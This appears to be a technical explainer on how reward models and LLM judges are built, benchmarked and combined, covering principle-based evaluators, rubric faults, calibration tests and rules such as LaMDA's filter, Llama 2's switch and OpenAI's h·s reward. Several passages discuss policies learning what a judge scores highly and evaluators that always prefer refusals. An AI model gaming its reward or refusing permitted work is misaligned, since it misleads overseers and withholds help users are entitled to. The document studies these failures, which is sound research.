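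A language model turned each comment into principles marked "yes", "no" or "partially", and had to cite the words that supported each one. For example, one annotator approved of some corrected code but wanted explanations inside it, which yielded a "yes" for following the user's requirements and a "no" for including inline comments. The team dropped every "partially" because it could mean 10% or 90%. They then kept a principle only if all the other annotators of that answer had raised a similar one. This filter cut 1.2 million principles to about 100,000. It guards against one person's quirks but also discards faults that only one annotator noticed. In a check of 126 samples, the majority of three volunteers agreed with the extracted principle 88.9% of the time.

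The evaluator reads a prompt, an answer and a principle, and its score is

score = log P(yes) − log P(no)

If the probability of "yes" is 0.8, the score is 1.39, and if the probability is 0.5, the score is 0. The score has a natural zero, unlike a Bradley-Terry score.

The table compares this evaluator with a Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data that has the same prompts and answers. RM-Bench and JudgeBench mainly test correctness. PrincipleBench has 487 pairs of answers for which three annotators agreed that only one answer met a criterion, such as clarity or the absence of repetition.

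| Evaluator | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PrincipleBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 78.5 | 68.9 | 89.5 |
| Reads a principle | 83.6 | 76.3 | 91.6 |
| Reads a principle, always "accuracy of information" | 81.9 | 70.9 | – |
| Reads a principle and reasons before answering | 86.2 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

For the second row, the team chose a principle to suit each part of the test, which gave the evaluator information that the Bradley-Terry model didn't have. When the evaluator used one principle throughout, its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7.4 points to 2.0. Much of the lead therefore came from telling the evaluator what to look for. That is fair, since a developer who uses such an evaluator can do the same, but the developer must know which criterion matters for each prompt.

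The version that writes out its reasoning was the best on correctness but worse than all four single-score evaluators on PrincipleBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models, which are trained heavily on mathematics and code, concentrate on correctness even when the criterion is something else. If so, such a judge's "clarity" score partly measures correctness. The reasoning version also takes over 10 seconds per task, compared with less than a tenth of a second for the simpler evaluator.

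### Judges trained on human critiques

Written reasons help a developer only if they are sound. Developers often train judges by rewarding them for picking the answer that people preferred, but a judge choosing between two answers can be right by luck. In the Alibaba study *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' critiques with those of human annotators. When the judge picked the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised judge with 7 billion parameters. All three date from 2025, and newer models may do better.

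One judge compared two answers about the causes of the French Revolution, called both accurate and chose the better organised one. The human annotator chose the same answer, but because the other contained historical errors. A judge that overlooks such errors and decides by organisation will choose the wrong answer when the inaccurate one is better organised.

The Alibaba team changed the reward for training the judge. A wrong verdict earns 0 and a right one earns 1, plus a bonus if another language model finds that the judge's critique makes the same main points as the human critique. On 49 hand-checked examples, GPT-5 mini recognised sound critiques 86% of the time when it had the human critique for comparison, but only 49% without it. The sample is tiny, but the difference is a good reason to pay people for critiques. Most datasets have no human critiques, so the team also trained a model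 to predict the bonus for examples without them.

The next table gives average accuracy over seven tests. "Score only" means an evaluator that outputs a number without giving reasons.

| Evaluator | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, score only | 8 billion | 65.7 |
| Skywork-Reward, score only | 8 billion | 68.7 |
| Judge, same training without the bonus | 7 billion | 61.6 |
| Judge with the bonus | 7 billion | 63.4 |
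| INF-ORM, score only | 70 billion | 71.8 |
| Judge with the bonus | 32 billion | 73.0 |
| GPT-5, no special training | not stated | 74.6 |

The paper prints an average of 64.8 for the smaller judge with the bonus, but the judge's seven results average 63.4, so the bonus added about 2 points. Among small models, those that only output a score were more accurate than the judge. The 32-billion-parameter judge beat a 70-billion-parameter scorer by a little over a point, although the two started from different base models. Wang and colleagues conclude that judges gain more from size, which fits these numbers but needs a test within a single family of models. For a developer with a small computing budget, a trained scorer still looks like the better choice.

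### Where people still come in

People still have to decide what the criteria are. Mu and colleagues assume that everyone concerned already agrees on which requests the model should refuse, and they treat reaching that agreement as outside their method. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts with about seven yes-or-no criteria each, all prepared by experts. The judge cost only about $12 for 50 training steps, so the experts' time was probably the larger expense. *Rubrics as Rewards* had language models write the rubrics because human-written ones were scarce in medicine and science. The models worked from reference answers, so the quality of those answers limits the quality of the rubrics.

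Preferences are the other main human contribution. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics for long research reports, rewarding it when its rubric scores the report people preferred above the one they rejected. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains both the rubric writer and the judge to predict preference labels. Training on preferences ties the rubrics to human judgement, including its biases. If a confident tone sways annotators, a rubric that rewards confidence will predict their choices well.

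Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, found that training the rubric writer with reinforcement learning raised accuracy at predicting preferences but made the rubrics less faithful to the task. Higher accuracy also didn't always lead to a better policy. A developer who wants readable reasons should therefore have people read the rubrics as well as measuring accuracy.

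Finally, people check the judge. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes how Xiaohongshu, the company behind the social platform RedNote, does this for its AI search. One group of annotators scores answers without seeing the judge's reasoning. Another group sees the reasoning and the evidence it cites, which helps them catch subtle errors but may lead them to trust the judge too much. When the groups disagree, senior experts decide and clarify the standard. Before a new version of the judge replaces the old one, it must do at least as well on a fixed test set and then run alongside the live system.

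### Faulty rubrics and different readings

New criteria are easy to write, but they are also easy to write badly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026), from Meta, lists the common faults: rubrics leave things out, mix several qualities in one item, reward what they should penalize, and repeat themselves. Repetition unintentionally changes how much each quality counts. If a rubric has four equally weighted items, and three check whether the facts are right while one checks clarity, accuracy counts three times as much as clarity.

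Meta's method splits broad rubric items into narrower ones, removes those that are redundant or favor worse responses, and gives less weight to items whose scores are correlated. Rewards in policy training rose by up to 160%, compared with about 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. The gains also carried over to two separate benchmarks, which is more convincing evidence because reward alone could rise if the policy had only learned to produce what the judge scores highly.

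A bad rubric can be worse than none. *C2* (2026) reports that rubrics a judge writes for itself, without further training, can mislead it. The paper therefore trains the judge on examples with a helpful rubric, a misleading one or none, so that it doesn't rely on every rubric equally. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained this way averaged 78.5%, as good as with rubrics from a model four times its size.

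Even a good rubric leaves room for interpretation. *Judging the Judges* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed only the judge, and the trained policies differed meaningfully. One judge may accept a single warning sentence as meeting "explains the risks", while another requires details. The policy therefore learns each criterion as one particular judge interprets it, and a developer who replaces the judge has to check every criterion again.

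Asking the judge several times reduces random variation. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) has a judge write its own principles and critiques for each prompt, repeats this several times and combines the results by voting. With enough repetitions, its 27-billion-parameter judge did better than much larger ones. But voting can't correct a misreading that occurs every time, and a developer who lets the judge choose the principles gives up control over the criteria.

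Written criteria work best when a developer can break the goal into statements that a reader could check, such as "the refusal lectures the user". They are also easy to update when a policy changes. For overall quality or taste, human preferences contain information that nobody has written down, which is why OpenAI kept its helpfulness reward model and added the rules to it.

### What developers report using

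The companies' papers describe mixtures of human labels and written criteria. NVIDIA trained its evaluator on yes-or-no principles drawn from human comments. When the team used the evaluator's reasoning version to train Qwen3-32B, an open language model, its score on Arena Hard v2, a test of difficult user requests, rose from 44.0 to 55.6. The score after training with the Bradley-Terry model was 47.5. The preference labels for DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness model came from an earlier DeepSeek model instead of people.

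A company's research paper doesn't prove that its products use the method. OpenAI's experiments, for example, used a simplified policy on harmful content that covered only four areas. Xiaohongshu's paper does describe a system in public use. Its evaluator combines programs that check features such as format and length with judges that people have calibrated. In a live comparison with the previous version of RedNote's AI search, the new version reduced the rate at which users searched again by 2.81% and raised the company's measure of satisfactory use by 1.03%. Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the judges contributed. After launch, Wu and colleagues kept the human checks and put every update to the judge through the same tests.

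## Testing whether an evaluator measures its criterion

An evaluator trained on harmlessness labels may have learned to score general quality instead of harmlessness. General quality agrees with most of the labels because good answers are usually harmless too. Either kind of evaluator could do well on a simple accuracy test, so a developer needs further tests to find out which one training has produced.

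### Accuracy and its ceiling

The simplest test is to keep some labelled pairs out of training and count how often the evaluator scores the chosen answer higher. When annotators disagree, no evaluator can reach 100%. Suppose two annotators agree on 69% of pairs, as they did on helpfulness in *Safe RLHF*, and each test label comes from one person. An evaluator does best by picking the answer that most people would choose. If a share p of people prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.69 when p is 0.81, so the maximum accuracy is 81%. If people are unanimous on some pairs and split 50:50 on the rest, the maximum is 69%.

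The true ceiling lies between these two figures, so the *Safe RLHF* reward model, which ranked 76–78% of helpfulness pairs correctly, may have had little room to improve. A developer can raise the ceiling by collecting more labels for each test pair. If p is always 0.81, using the majority label of three annotators raises it from 81% to 90%.

The ceiling also depends on the criterion. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines repeated judgements in MultiPref and finds that annotators preferred opposite answers in 43% of the helpfulness comparisons, whereas labels were fully consistent in 87% of the harmlessness comparisons. The higher agreement doesn't necessarily make harmlessness easier to learn. If most of the prompts were ordinary, annotators may have agreed that both answers were harmless, and such pairs can't show whether an evaluator recognises harm.

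### Comparing each evaluator with every criterion

In a cross-test, people judge the same answers on several criteria, and the developer compares each evaluator's scores with the judgements on every criterion. Each evaluator should predict its own criterion better than the other evaluators do. Llama 2's developers ran such a test on their two reward models.

The table below shows invented correlations for two evaluators, both called "harmlessness". Assume that people's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness correlate at 0.60.

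| Evaluator (invented data) | Human helpfulness ratings | Human harmlessness ratings |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.45 |

B measures general quality rather than harmlessness, though the last column alone would make it look about as good as A. B predicts helpfulness much better than harmlessness, and its correlation of 0.45 with harmlessness is exactly what an evaluator would get if its scores contained no information about harm beyond what helpfulness provides (0.75 × 0.60). Among answers that people find equally helpful, B's scores would have no correlation with harmlessness, while A's would have a correlation of about 0.42.

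Cross-tests work poorly when the criteria overlap heavily. Correctness and helpfulness grades in HelpSteer2 correlate at 0.94, so even a perfect correctness evaluator would predict helpfulness well. Testing on pairs where the two criteria favour different answers avoids much of this problem. Noisy ratings can also mislead, because even a good evaluator will have a low correlation with them.

Reporting accuracy separately for each criterion is not enough to show that an evaluator measures its criterion. RMB, a benchmark from 2024, has separate questions for helpfulness and harmlessness. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that one of its 8-billion-parameter models scored 82.3% on helpfulness and 82.8% on harmlessness in the part of the test where the best answer has to beat several others. That model gives each answer a single score and has no separate evaluator for harmlessness, so the results show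 only that its overall preferences suit both kinds of question.

### Whether a score keeps its meaning

An evaluator is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often annotators apply the label. If it gives each of 1,000 answers a 30% chance of being harmful, annotators should call about 300 of them harmful. A developer should check this separately for each kind of prompt, because errors can cancel out in the overall rate. Suppose half the answers are about medicine and half are about programming. Annotators might call 45% of the medical answers harmful but only 15% of the programming ones. The overall rate would still be 30%, but a fixed threshold would let through too many harmful medical answers and block too many harmless programming ones.

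Scores learned only from comparisons have no fixed zero, so the developer can check the differences between scores instead. Under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators should prefer a response that scores 1 point higher than another about 73% of the time, whether the prompt asks for a poem or a tax calculation.

A weaker check is whether an evaluator is right more often when it is confident. The evaluator in *Diffusion Reward Models* draws many possible scores for each answer, which shows how uncertain it is. Setting aside the 30% of RMB pairs with the least certain scores raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1% for helpfulness and from 74.0% to 78.5% for harmlessness. Confidence therefore predicted accuracy for both criteria, but less strongly for harmlessness.

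*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a related test called Ties, whose questions have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". An evaluator should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong should be larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose the correct colours score between 2.0 and 2.6. If the best wrong answer scores 1.0, the gap is 1.0 and the spread is 0.6, so the evaluator passes. If the best wrong answer scores 1.8, the ranking is still correct, but the gap is only 0.2 and the evaluator fails. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from the lowest-scoring correct colour to the highest than by switching from the wrong answer to the lowest-scoring correct colour. Ties only compares answers to the same prompt, so it can't show whether a score of 2.0 means the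 same for another prompt.

### Changing one property at a time

All these tests use answers that differ in many ways. In a controlled edit, the developer changes one property of an answer and records every score before and after. Adding a false date should lower the correctness score and leave the coherence score unchanged. Repeating a point in different words should raise the verbosity score but not the correctness score. If a more confident tone raises the correctness score, the evaluator has probably learned the annotators' bias towards confident answers.

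RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, applies this idea to evaluators with a single score. According to *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026), the benchmark targets two weaknesses that the first RewardBench rarely exposes, missing small errors and preferring a polished style. It inserts errors deliberately and varies the style of the answers separately. The style favours the correct answer in the easy version and the answer with the error in the hard version. The table shows accuracy as reported by *Skywork-Reward-V2*; guessing would give 50%.

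| Evaluator | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8 billion parameters | 80.4 | 71.5 | 55.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 v0.2, 27 billion | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3, 8 billion | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The 27-billion-parameter model did worse than guessing on the hard version, so better style usually outweighed the error. A bigger network doesn't seem to fix this. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on Skywork's earlier preference data and got almost the same results (87.6, 70.6 and 42.4). ArmoRM, which subtracts part of its verbosity score from its other scores, has a smaller gap between easy and hard than the two larger models, but its easy score is the lowest.

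Controlled edits can also reveal that an evaluator has learned patterns specific to a benchmark. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) edited the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench, which end with an instruction to repeat the chosen letter five times, as in "KKKKK". He removed the instruction and the repeated letters, which don't affect which answer is right. Accuracy fell by 4.6 to 5.9 points for four Skywork models and by 13.6 points (about 21 questions), from 80.5% to 66.9%, for a fifth, which had the highest benchmark scores. Wang suspects that the fifth model's training data overlapped with the benchmark but says the test can't prove it, and Skywork had not released the training data.

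### What changed in RewardBench 2

By 2025 the best models scored above 95% on the original *RewardBench* (2024). Malik and colleagues made a harder version that sets each correct answer against three wrong ones instead of one, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%. About 70% of the prompts came from real users and had not appeared in earlier tests, so evaluators were less likely to have seen them in training. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original.

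The 1,865 prompts fall into six domains:

- Factuality (475 prompts): the wrong answers contain invented facts or other basic errors.
- Precise instruction following (160): only one answer obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter "u", and a program checks it.
- Math (183): only one answer reaches the right result.
- Safety (450): the correct answer refuses and the other three comply.
- Focus (495): the wrong answers respond to a slightly altered prompt and so miss the point.
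- Ties (102): the questions with several correct answers.

The next table shows why the average can be misleading. The first row comes from Skywork's own report and the others from Malik and colleagues. LMUnit and Gemini 2.5 Pro are language models used as judges.

| Evaluator | Factuality | Precise instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B, extra data | 87.9 | 67.8 | 83.1 | 97.3 | 99.2 | 83.9 | 86.5 |
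| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit, Qwen2.5 72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |

The model in the first row had the largest drop in JudgeBench accuracy after Wang's edit. *Open Rubric System* (2026) reports a higher average, 90.7, for a judge with 235 billion parameters. The judge identifies how two answers differ, writes criteria for those differences and then compares the answers. The developers measured this themselves, so it should count for less than an independent test. An 8-billion-parameter judge using the same method averaged 75.1, with 88.5% on Safety but only 26.9% on precise instructions, barely better than guessing.

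Averages from different papers may also leave out different questions. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, drops Ties because its judges have to choose a single best answer.

The domains are types of prompt, not separate criteria, but a developer can use them for a rough cross-test. A harmlessness evaluator should do well on Safety, and there is no obvious reason it should do well on Math. If it scores highly on both, it is probably measuring general quality. A high Safety score alone is weak evidence, because an evaluator that always prefers refusals would get nearly every Safety question right. The harmlessness-only models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained had almost exactly this fault, so the developer also needs harmless prompts for which a refusal is the wrong answer.

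### Benchmarks with a label for each criterion

*Multi-Crit* (2025) comes closer to a real cross-test. It tests judges on questions with images, using pairs of answers that people have labelled on several criteria rather than for overall quality. The judge receives the question, both answers and one criterion at a time. To match the labels, it has to change its choice when people favour different answers on different criteria, which a judge of general quality would fail to do.

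*ProfBench* (2025) tests judges on criteria that require professional knowledge. A judge reads an answer and one criterion, without the original task, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. The benchmark measures the judge's accuracy and whether it favours some language models over others. For each of three models, it calculates how much too generous or too harsh the judge is compared with human labels. The bias index is the difference between the highest and lowest of these values. If they range from 5 points too generous to 2 points too harsh, the index is 7. A judge that is 5 points too generous to all three models has an index of 0, because the error would not affect how it ranks them.

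Both benchmarks supply the criterion, so they can't test whether a judge can identify what to assess. *RubricBench* (2026) compares judges that write their own rubrics with judges that use rubrics written by people. Judges did consistently worse with their own rubrics, and extra computation at test time didn't eliminate the difference. A judge tested with expert rubrics is therefore likely to do worse when it has to write its own.

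### Whether a good score leads to a good policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good predictor of its performance in best-of-n selection. Malik and colleagues had a language model write 16 answers to each prompt in seven tests of skills such as mathematics and programming, then had each of 113 reward models pick one answer per prompt. The correlation between a reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 and the quality of its picks was 0.87. Factuality was the benchmark's most predictive domain.

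The results of policy training are harder to predict from a reward model's benchmark score. The same team trained policies with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a comparable policy trained directly on preference pairs averaged 60.3. Reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies that averaged about 60, as long as they were built from the same language model as the policy and trained on similar kinds of prompts. When either condition was not met, results fell sharply, and some reward models with top benchmark scores failed to improve the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the training recipe of a leading reward model to their own model instead of downloading that reward model.

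*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with a worse policy. A small experiment in *Diffusion Reward Models* suggests that relying on one benchmark is still risky. ArmoRM scored higher than FsfairX on RewardBench 2 (66.5 compared with 62.9), but the policy trained with ArmoRM did worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversation (71.5 compared with 73.6). The average over five benchmarks ranked FsfairX higher, which matched the policy results. Two reward models are too few to establish a rule, but checking more than one benchmark takes far less compute than training a policy.

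### Looking inside the network

Behavioural tests cover only the answers a developer thinks to try. Inspecting the network may suggest other answers to test. A head's score is a weighted sum of features, so its weights define a direction, and the score rises as the features move along it. Since each layer adds to the features, a researcher can calculate how much each part of the network contributed to the score.

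*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) provides software that can read a separate direction for each of ArmoRM's 19 objectives and compare directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It reports a conflict when the cosine is below −0.3. The published test, on ArmoRM and an earlier Skywork model, covers only four broad directions, not the 19 objectives. The cosines ranged from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM and from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork, so the test found no conflicts.

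This test can't replace a cross-test, because two heads whose directions are at right angles can still give correlated scores if the features they use tend to rise and fall together. Criteria can also conflict on a particular prompt even when their directions don't.

Nadaf also compared the parts of the network that contributed most to each criterion's score. The top ten parts were nearly the same for every criterion in Skywork but overlapped about half as much in ArmoRM, as one might expect from a model with many heads. But a large contribution doesn't show that a part is necessary. In one helpfulness pair, the largest contribution to Skywork's score, 5.60 points, came from the last layer. When Nadaf replaced parts of the network's activity with activity from the rejected answer, the largest change, 30.31 points, came from the first layer. Across six such comparisons, contributions didn't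 predict the effects of replacement, although each comparison used a single pair.

The software's tests for bias are even smaller, with two or three pairs for most properties. ArmoRM seemed to score responses with a confident tone higher, and Skywork seemed to score them lower. These tests are too small to establish either effect, but they justify running a proper controlled edit.

### The words that score highest and lowest

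Another approach is to score every possible short answer to a question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten reward models, including ArmoRM, with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary as the reply, about 128,000 or 256,000 entries depending on the model.

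Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One, built on Google's Gemma, put "love" and "wonder" near the top and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. The other, built on Meta's Llama, gave high scores to "freedom" and its lowest scores mainly to fragments of computer code. Both also put some words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals", near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that these words appear mostly in rejected answers in the training data, so the models learned to penalise the words themselves. An evaluator with this fault could predict harmlessness labels accurately and still give a low score to a kind and useful answer about gay parents.

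Even after the team accounted for how positive the words were, common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, which neither helpfulness nor harmlessness explains. This happened in five of the ten models for this question and in eight when the question was about the worst thing ever.

Part of the score seems to come from the underlying language model rather than the annotators. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested this using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. Llama-based reward models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. This moderate difference remained when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data, and it was also present in the original language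 models. Two developers could therefore use the same annotations and end up with evaluators that favour different values.

One-word answers are unusual, and most of the rankings give no evidence of how a model would score a full paragraph. The rankings are most useful for choosing controlled edits. For example, a developer could change "my neighbour" to "my gay neighbour" in a harmless answer and see whether the harmlessness score falls.

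## Joining several scores into one decision

Separate evaluators for helpfulness and harmlessness produce two scores for each answer. A formula called a combination rule turns them into the single score needed for selection or training. Two developers with identical evaluators can train quite different assistants if they use different rules.

### Filtering first, then ranking

Google's LaMDA used its scores one after the other. The model wrote several candidate replies, and Thoppilan and colleagues discarded those whose predicted harmlessness fell below a threshold. They ranked the rest by

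score = 3 · P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the predicted probability that a reply meets the criterion. They settled on the factor of 3 because it worked well in practice. The table shows three invented candidates.

| Candidate | Harmless | Sensible | Specific | Interesting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 3.40 |
| B | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.70 |
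| C | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 4.55 |

With a threshold of 0.8, the filter removes C despite its high score, and B wins. The main advantage of a filter is that a candidate can't make up for harm by being witty.

Sensibleness matters more in this formula than its weight of 3 suggests. In LaMDA's labels, only a sensible reply could count as specific or interesting, so the chance that a reply is specific is the chance that it is sensible times the chance that it is specific if it is sensible. If the predictions are accurate, P(sensible) is a factor in all three terms, and halving it halves the whole score.

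A threshold ignores differences on either side of it. If the threshold is 0.8, the filter treats a reply with a predicted harmlessness of 0.81 the same as one at 0.99 but rejects one at 0.79. If no candidate passes, the developer must supply a stock reply. A filter also suits selection better than policy training, because it doesn't reward the policy for making a very harmful reply less harmful unless the reply passes. Google used its filter to select replies and to clean training data, cutting 2.5 million turns of dialogue to 800,000. It then trained LaMDA to write replies like the ones that remained.

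### Adding the scores

The most common rule is a weighted sum:

score = w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness

The weight w reflects the relative importance of two scores only if their scales are comparable. Suppose two answers to the same prompt typically differ by 5 points on helpfulness and 0.5 points on harmlessness. With w at 0.5, these differences become 2.5 and 0.25, so helpfulness decides almost every case even though the weights are equal. A developer can correct this by dividing each score by its standard deviation over a sample of answers, but the result depends on the sample. Harmlessness scores hardly vary among answers to recipe questions, so dividing by a standard deviation measured on those answers would make harmlessness count for far more on other kinds of prompts.

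Once the scores are on the same scale, the weight w determines how much gain on one criterion makes up for a loss on another. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25, gaining 1 point of helpfulness makes up for losing 3 points of harmlessness. With Bradley-Terry scores, a point reflects how reliably annotators agree that one answer is better, not how much better it is, so the weighted sum balances their agreement about helpfulness against their agreement about harmlessness.

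A weighted sum also lets a high score on one criterion offset a low score on another. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers and a reference answer for each criterion. Annotators would prefer the first answer to the reference 90% of the time on both criteria. They would prefer the second 99% of the time on one criterion but only 45% on the other. When these percentages are converted to Bradley-Terry scores, each answer's total is about 4.4, so an equal-weight sum rates them the same.

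Changing the weight doesn't always help. Suppose three answers score 10 and 0, 0 and 10, and 4 and 4 on the two criteria. For any w, one of the lopsided answers has a weighted sum of at least 5, while the balanced answer has 4, so no weighted sum will select the balanced answer, even if everyone who reads all three would choose it.

### Asking for answers that are good on every criterion

Wang and colleagues changed the terms in the sum. They wanted a policy that favours answers in proportion to their chance of being good on every criterion. An answer counts as good on a criterion if annotators would prefer it to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of that is sigmoid(r − ref), where r is the answer's score and ref is the reference's score.

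The reward that achieves this follows from the KL penalty. With a penalty of strength β, the best possible policy multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If β is 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the chance that the answer is good, this multiplies the original probability by exactly that chance. For several criteria, the chances multiply if the judgements are independent of one another, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

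reward = log sigmoid(r₁ − ref₁) + log sigmoid(r₂ − ref₂) + …

The table compares two answers that tie under a plain sum.

| Scores relative to the references | Plain sum | Chance of being good on both | Sum of log-sigmoids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −2 | 2 | 12% | −2.15 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 53% | −0.63 |

The balanced answer now wins clearly. The formula in effect adjusts the weights for each answer. If the first answer scores 4 for helpfulness and −2 for harmlessness, a small improvement in harmlessness raises its reward about 49 times as much as an equal improvement in helpfulness. Once an answer is well above the reference, further gains matter little. If its chance of beating the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, training on the raw score makes it about ten times as likely relative to the original policy, whereas the new reward makes it only 1% more likely.

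The references act as weights. A low reference for helpfulness is easy to beat, so the policy soon gains more by improving harmlessness. For harmlessness alone, the researchers used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. A refusal would be too easy to beat on helpfulness, so for that criterion they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and set the reference at the 85th percentile. When they combined the two criteria in best-of-n selection, they lowered both references to the median, because beating a high standard on both at once is much harder.

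Subtracting the reference's score also cancels the arbitrary constant that Bradley-Terry scores can include for each prompt. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference gave worse results on helpfulness.

The assumption of independence is the weak point. The balanced answer has a 73% chance of being good on each criterion. If the same people approve of it on both, the chance that it is good on both is also 73%. If the people who object to it on one criterion all approve of it on the other, the chance is 46%. A developer can't tell from the two evaluators' scores which case applies, because each evaluator was trained only on its own criterion.

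Wang and colleagues trained small reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves of HH-RLHF. They counted an answer as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both criteria. For the plain sum, they tried nine weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. The sum of log-sigmoids still won more often, in both best-of-n selection and policy training, and its answers scored more evenly on the two criteria. This definition of a win somewhat favours the log-sigmoid sum, which was designed for nearly the same goal. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might prefer the plain sum's answers.

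### Switching between scores

Llama 2's developers avoided adding the scores at all. For each answer, Touvron and colleagues used only one of the two, both of which ran from 0 to 1:

- the harmlessness score, if they had tagged the prompt as likely to provoke harm or if the harmlessness score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score, in every other case.

On Meta's harmlessness test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were harmful (the precision), but the threshold caught only 55% of the harmful answers (the recall). The tags cover some of the rest if the developers recognise the dangerous prompts in advance. After choosing a score, the team converted it from the range 0 to 1 to an unbounded scale with the logit function, the inverse of the sigmoid. They then whitened the results, shifting and rescaling them to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This made training more stable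 and kept the rewards balanced against the KL penalty.

A switch is easy to understand, and it keeps a harmlessness evaluator that scores recipes oddly from affecting their reward. But it also makes the reward jump suddenly, so a small evaluator error can change it a lot. On an untagged prompt, an answer with a helpfulness score of 0.90 and a harmlessness score of 0.16 gets a reward of 0.90. If an error of 0.02 lowers the harmlessness score to 0.14, the reward also drops to 0.14, a fall of 4 points on the logit scale before whitening.

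The jump can also raise the reward when an answer becomes more harmful. If an untagged answer scores 0.05 for helpfulness and 0.16 for harmlessness, its reward is 0.05. A more harmful version that scores 0.14 for harmlessness would get a reward of 0.14. A developer could prevent this by using the lower of the two scores whenever harmlessness is below the threshold.

On tagged prompts, the rule ignores helpfulness altogether, as DeepSeek-R1's does, so the policy gains nothing by adding useful advice to a refusal.

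### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI wanted its models to give useful advice in these cases. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained GPT-5 after finding that earlier models relied too heavily on the apparent intent of a request. For example, its o3 model gave full technical details in reply to a neutral question about igniting a firework material at a distance, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious.

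The new method judges the answer instead of the request. One reward model gives a harmlessness score s, which is 1 if the answer complies fully with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. Another gives a helpfulness score h between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or, if that isn't allowed, by explaining why and offering safe alternatives. The reward is

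r = h · s

The next table applies this to three invented answers to a question that could serve either a chemistry student or a poisoner.

| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Flat refusal | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safety advice | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The general explanation wins easily, as intended. Multiplying scores is closely related to adding log-sigmoids, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If h and s were the probabilities of being good on each criterion, both methods would give the same ranking in best-of-n selection. They differ in policy training because the logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches 0. For an otherwise perfect answer, lowering s from 0.10 to 0.01 reduces the product by only 0.09, but reduces the sum of the logarithms by 2.3.

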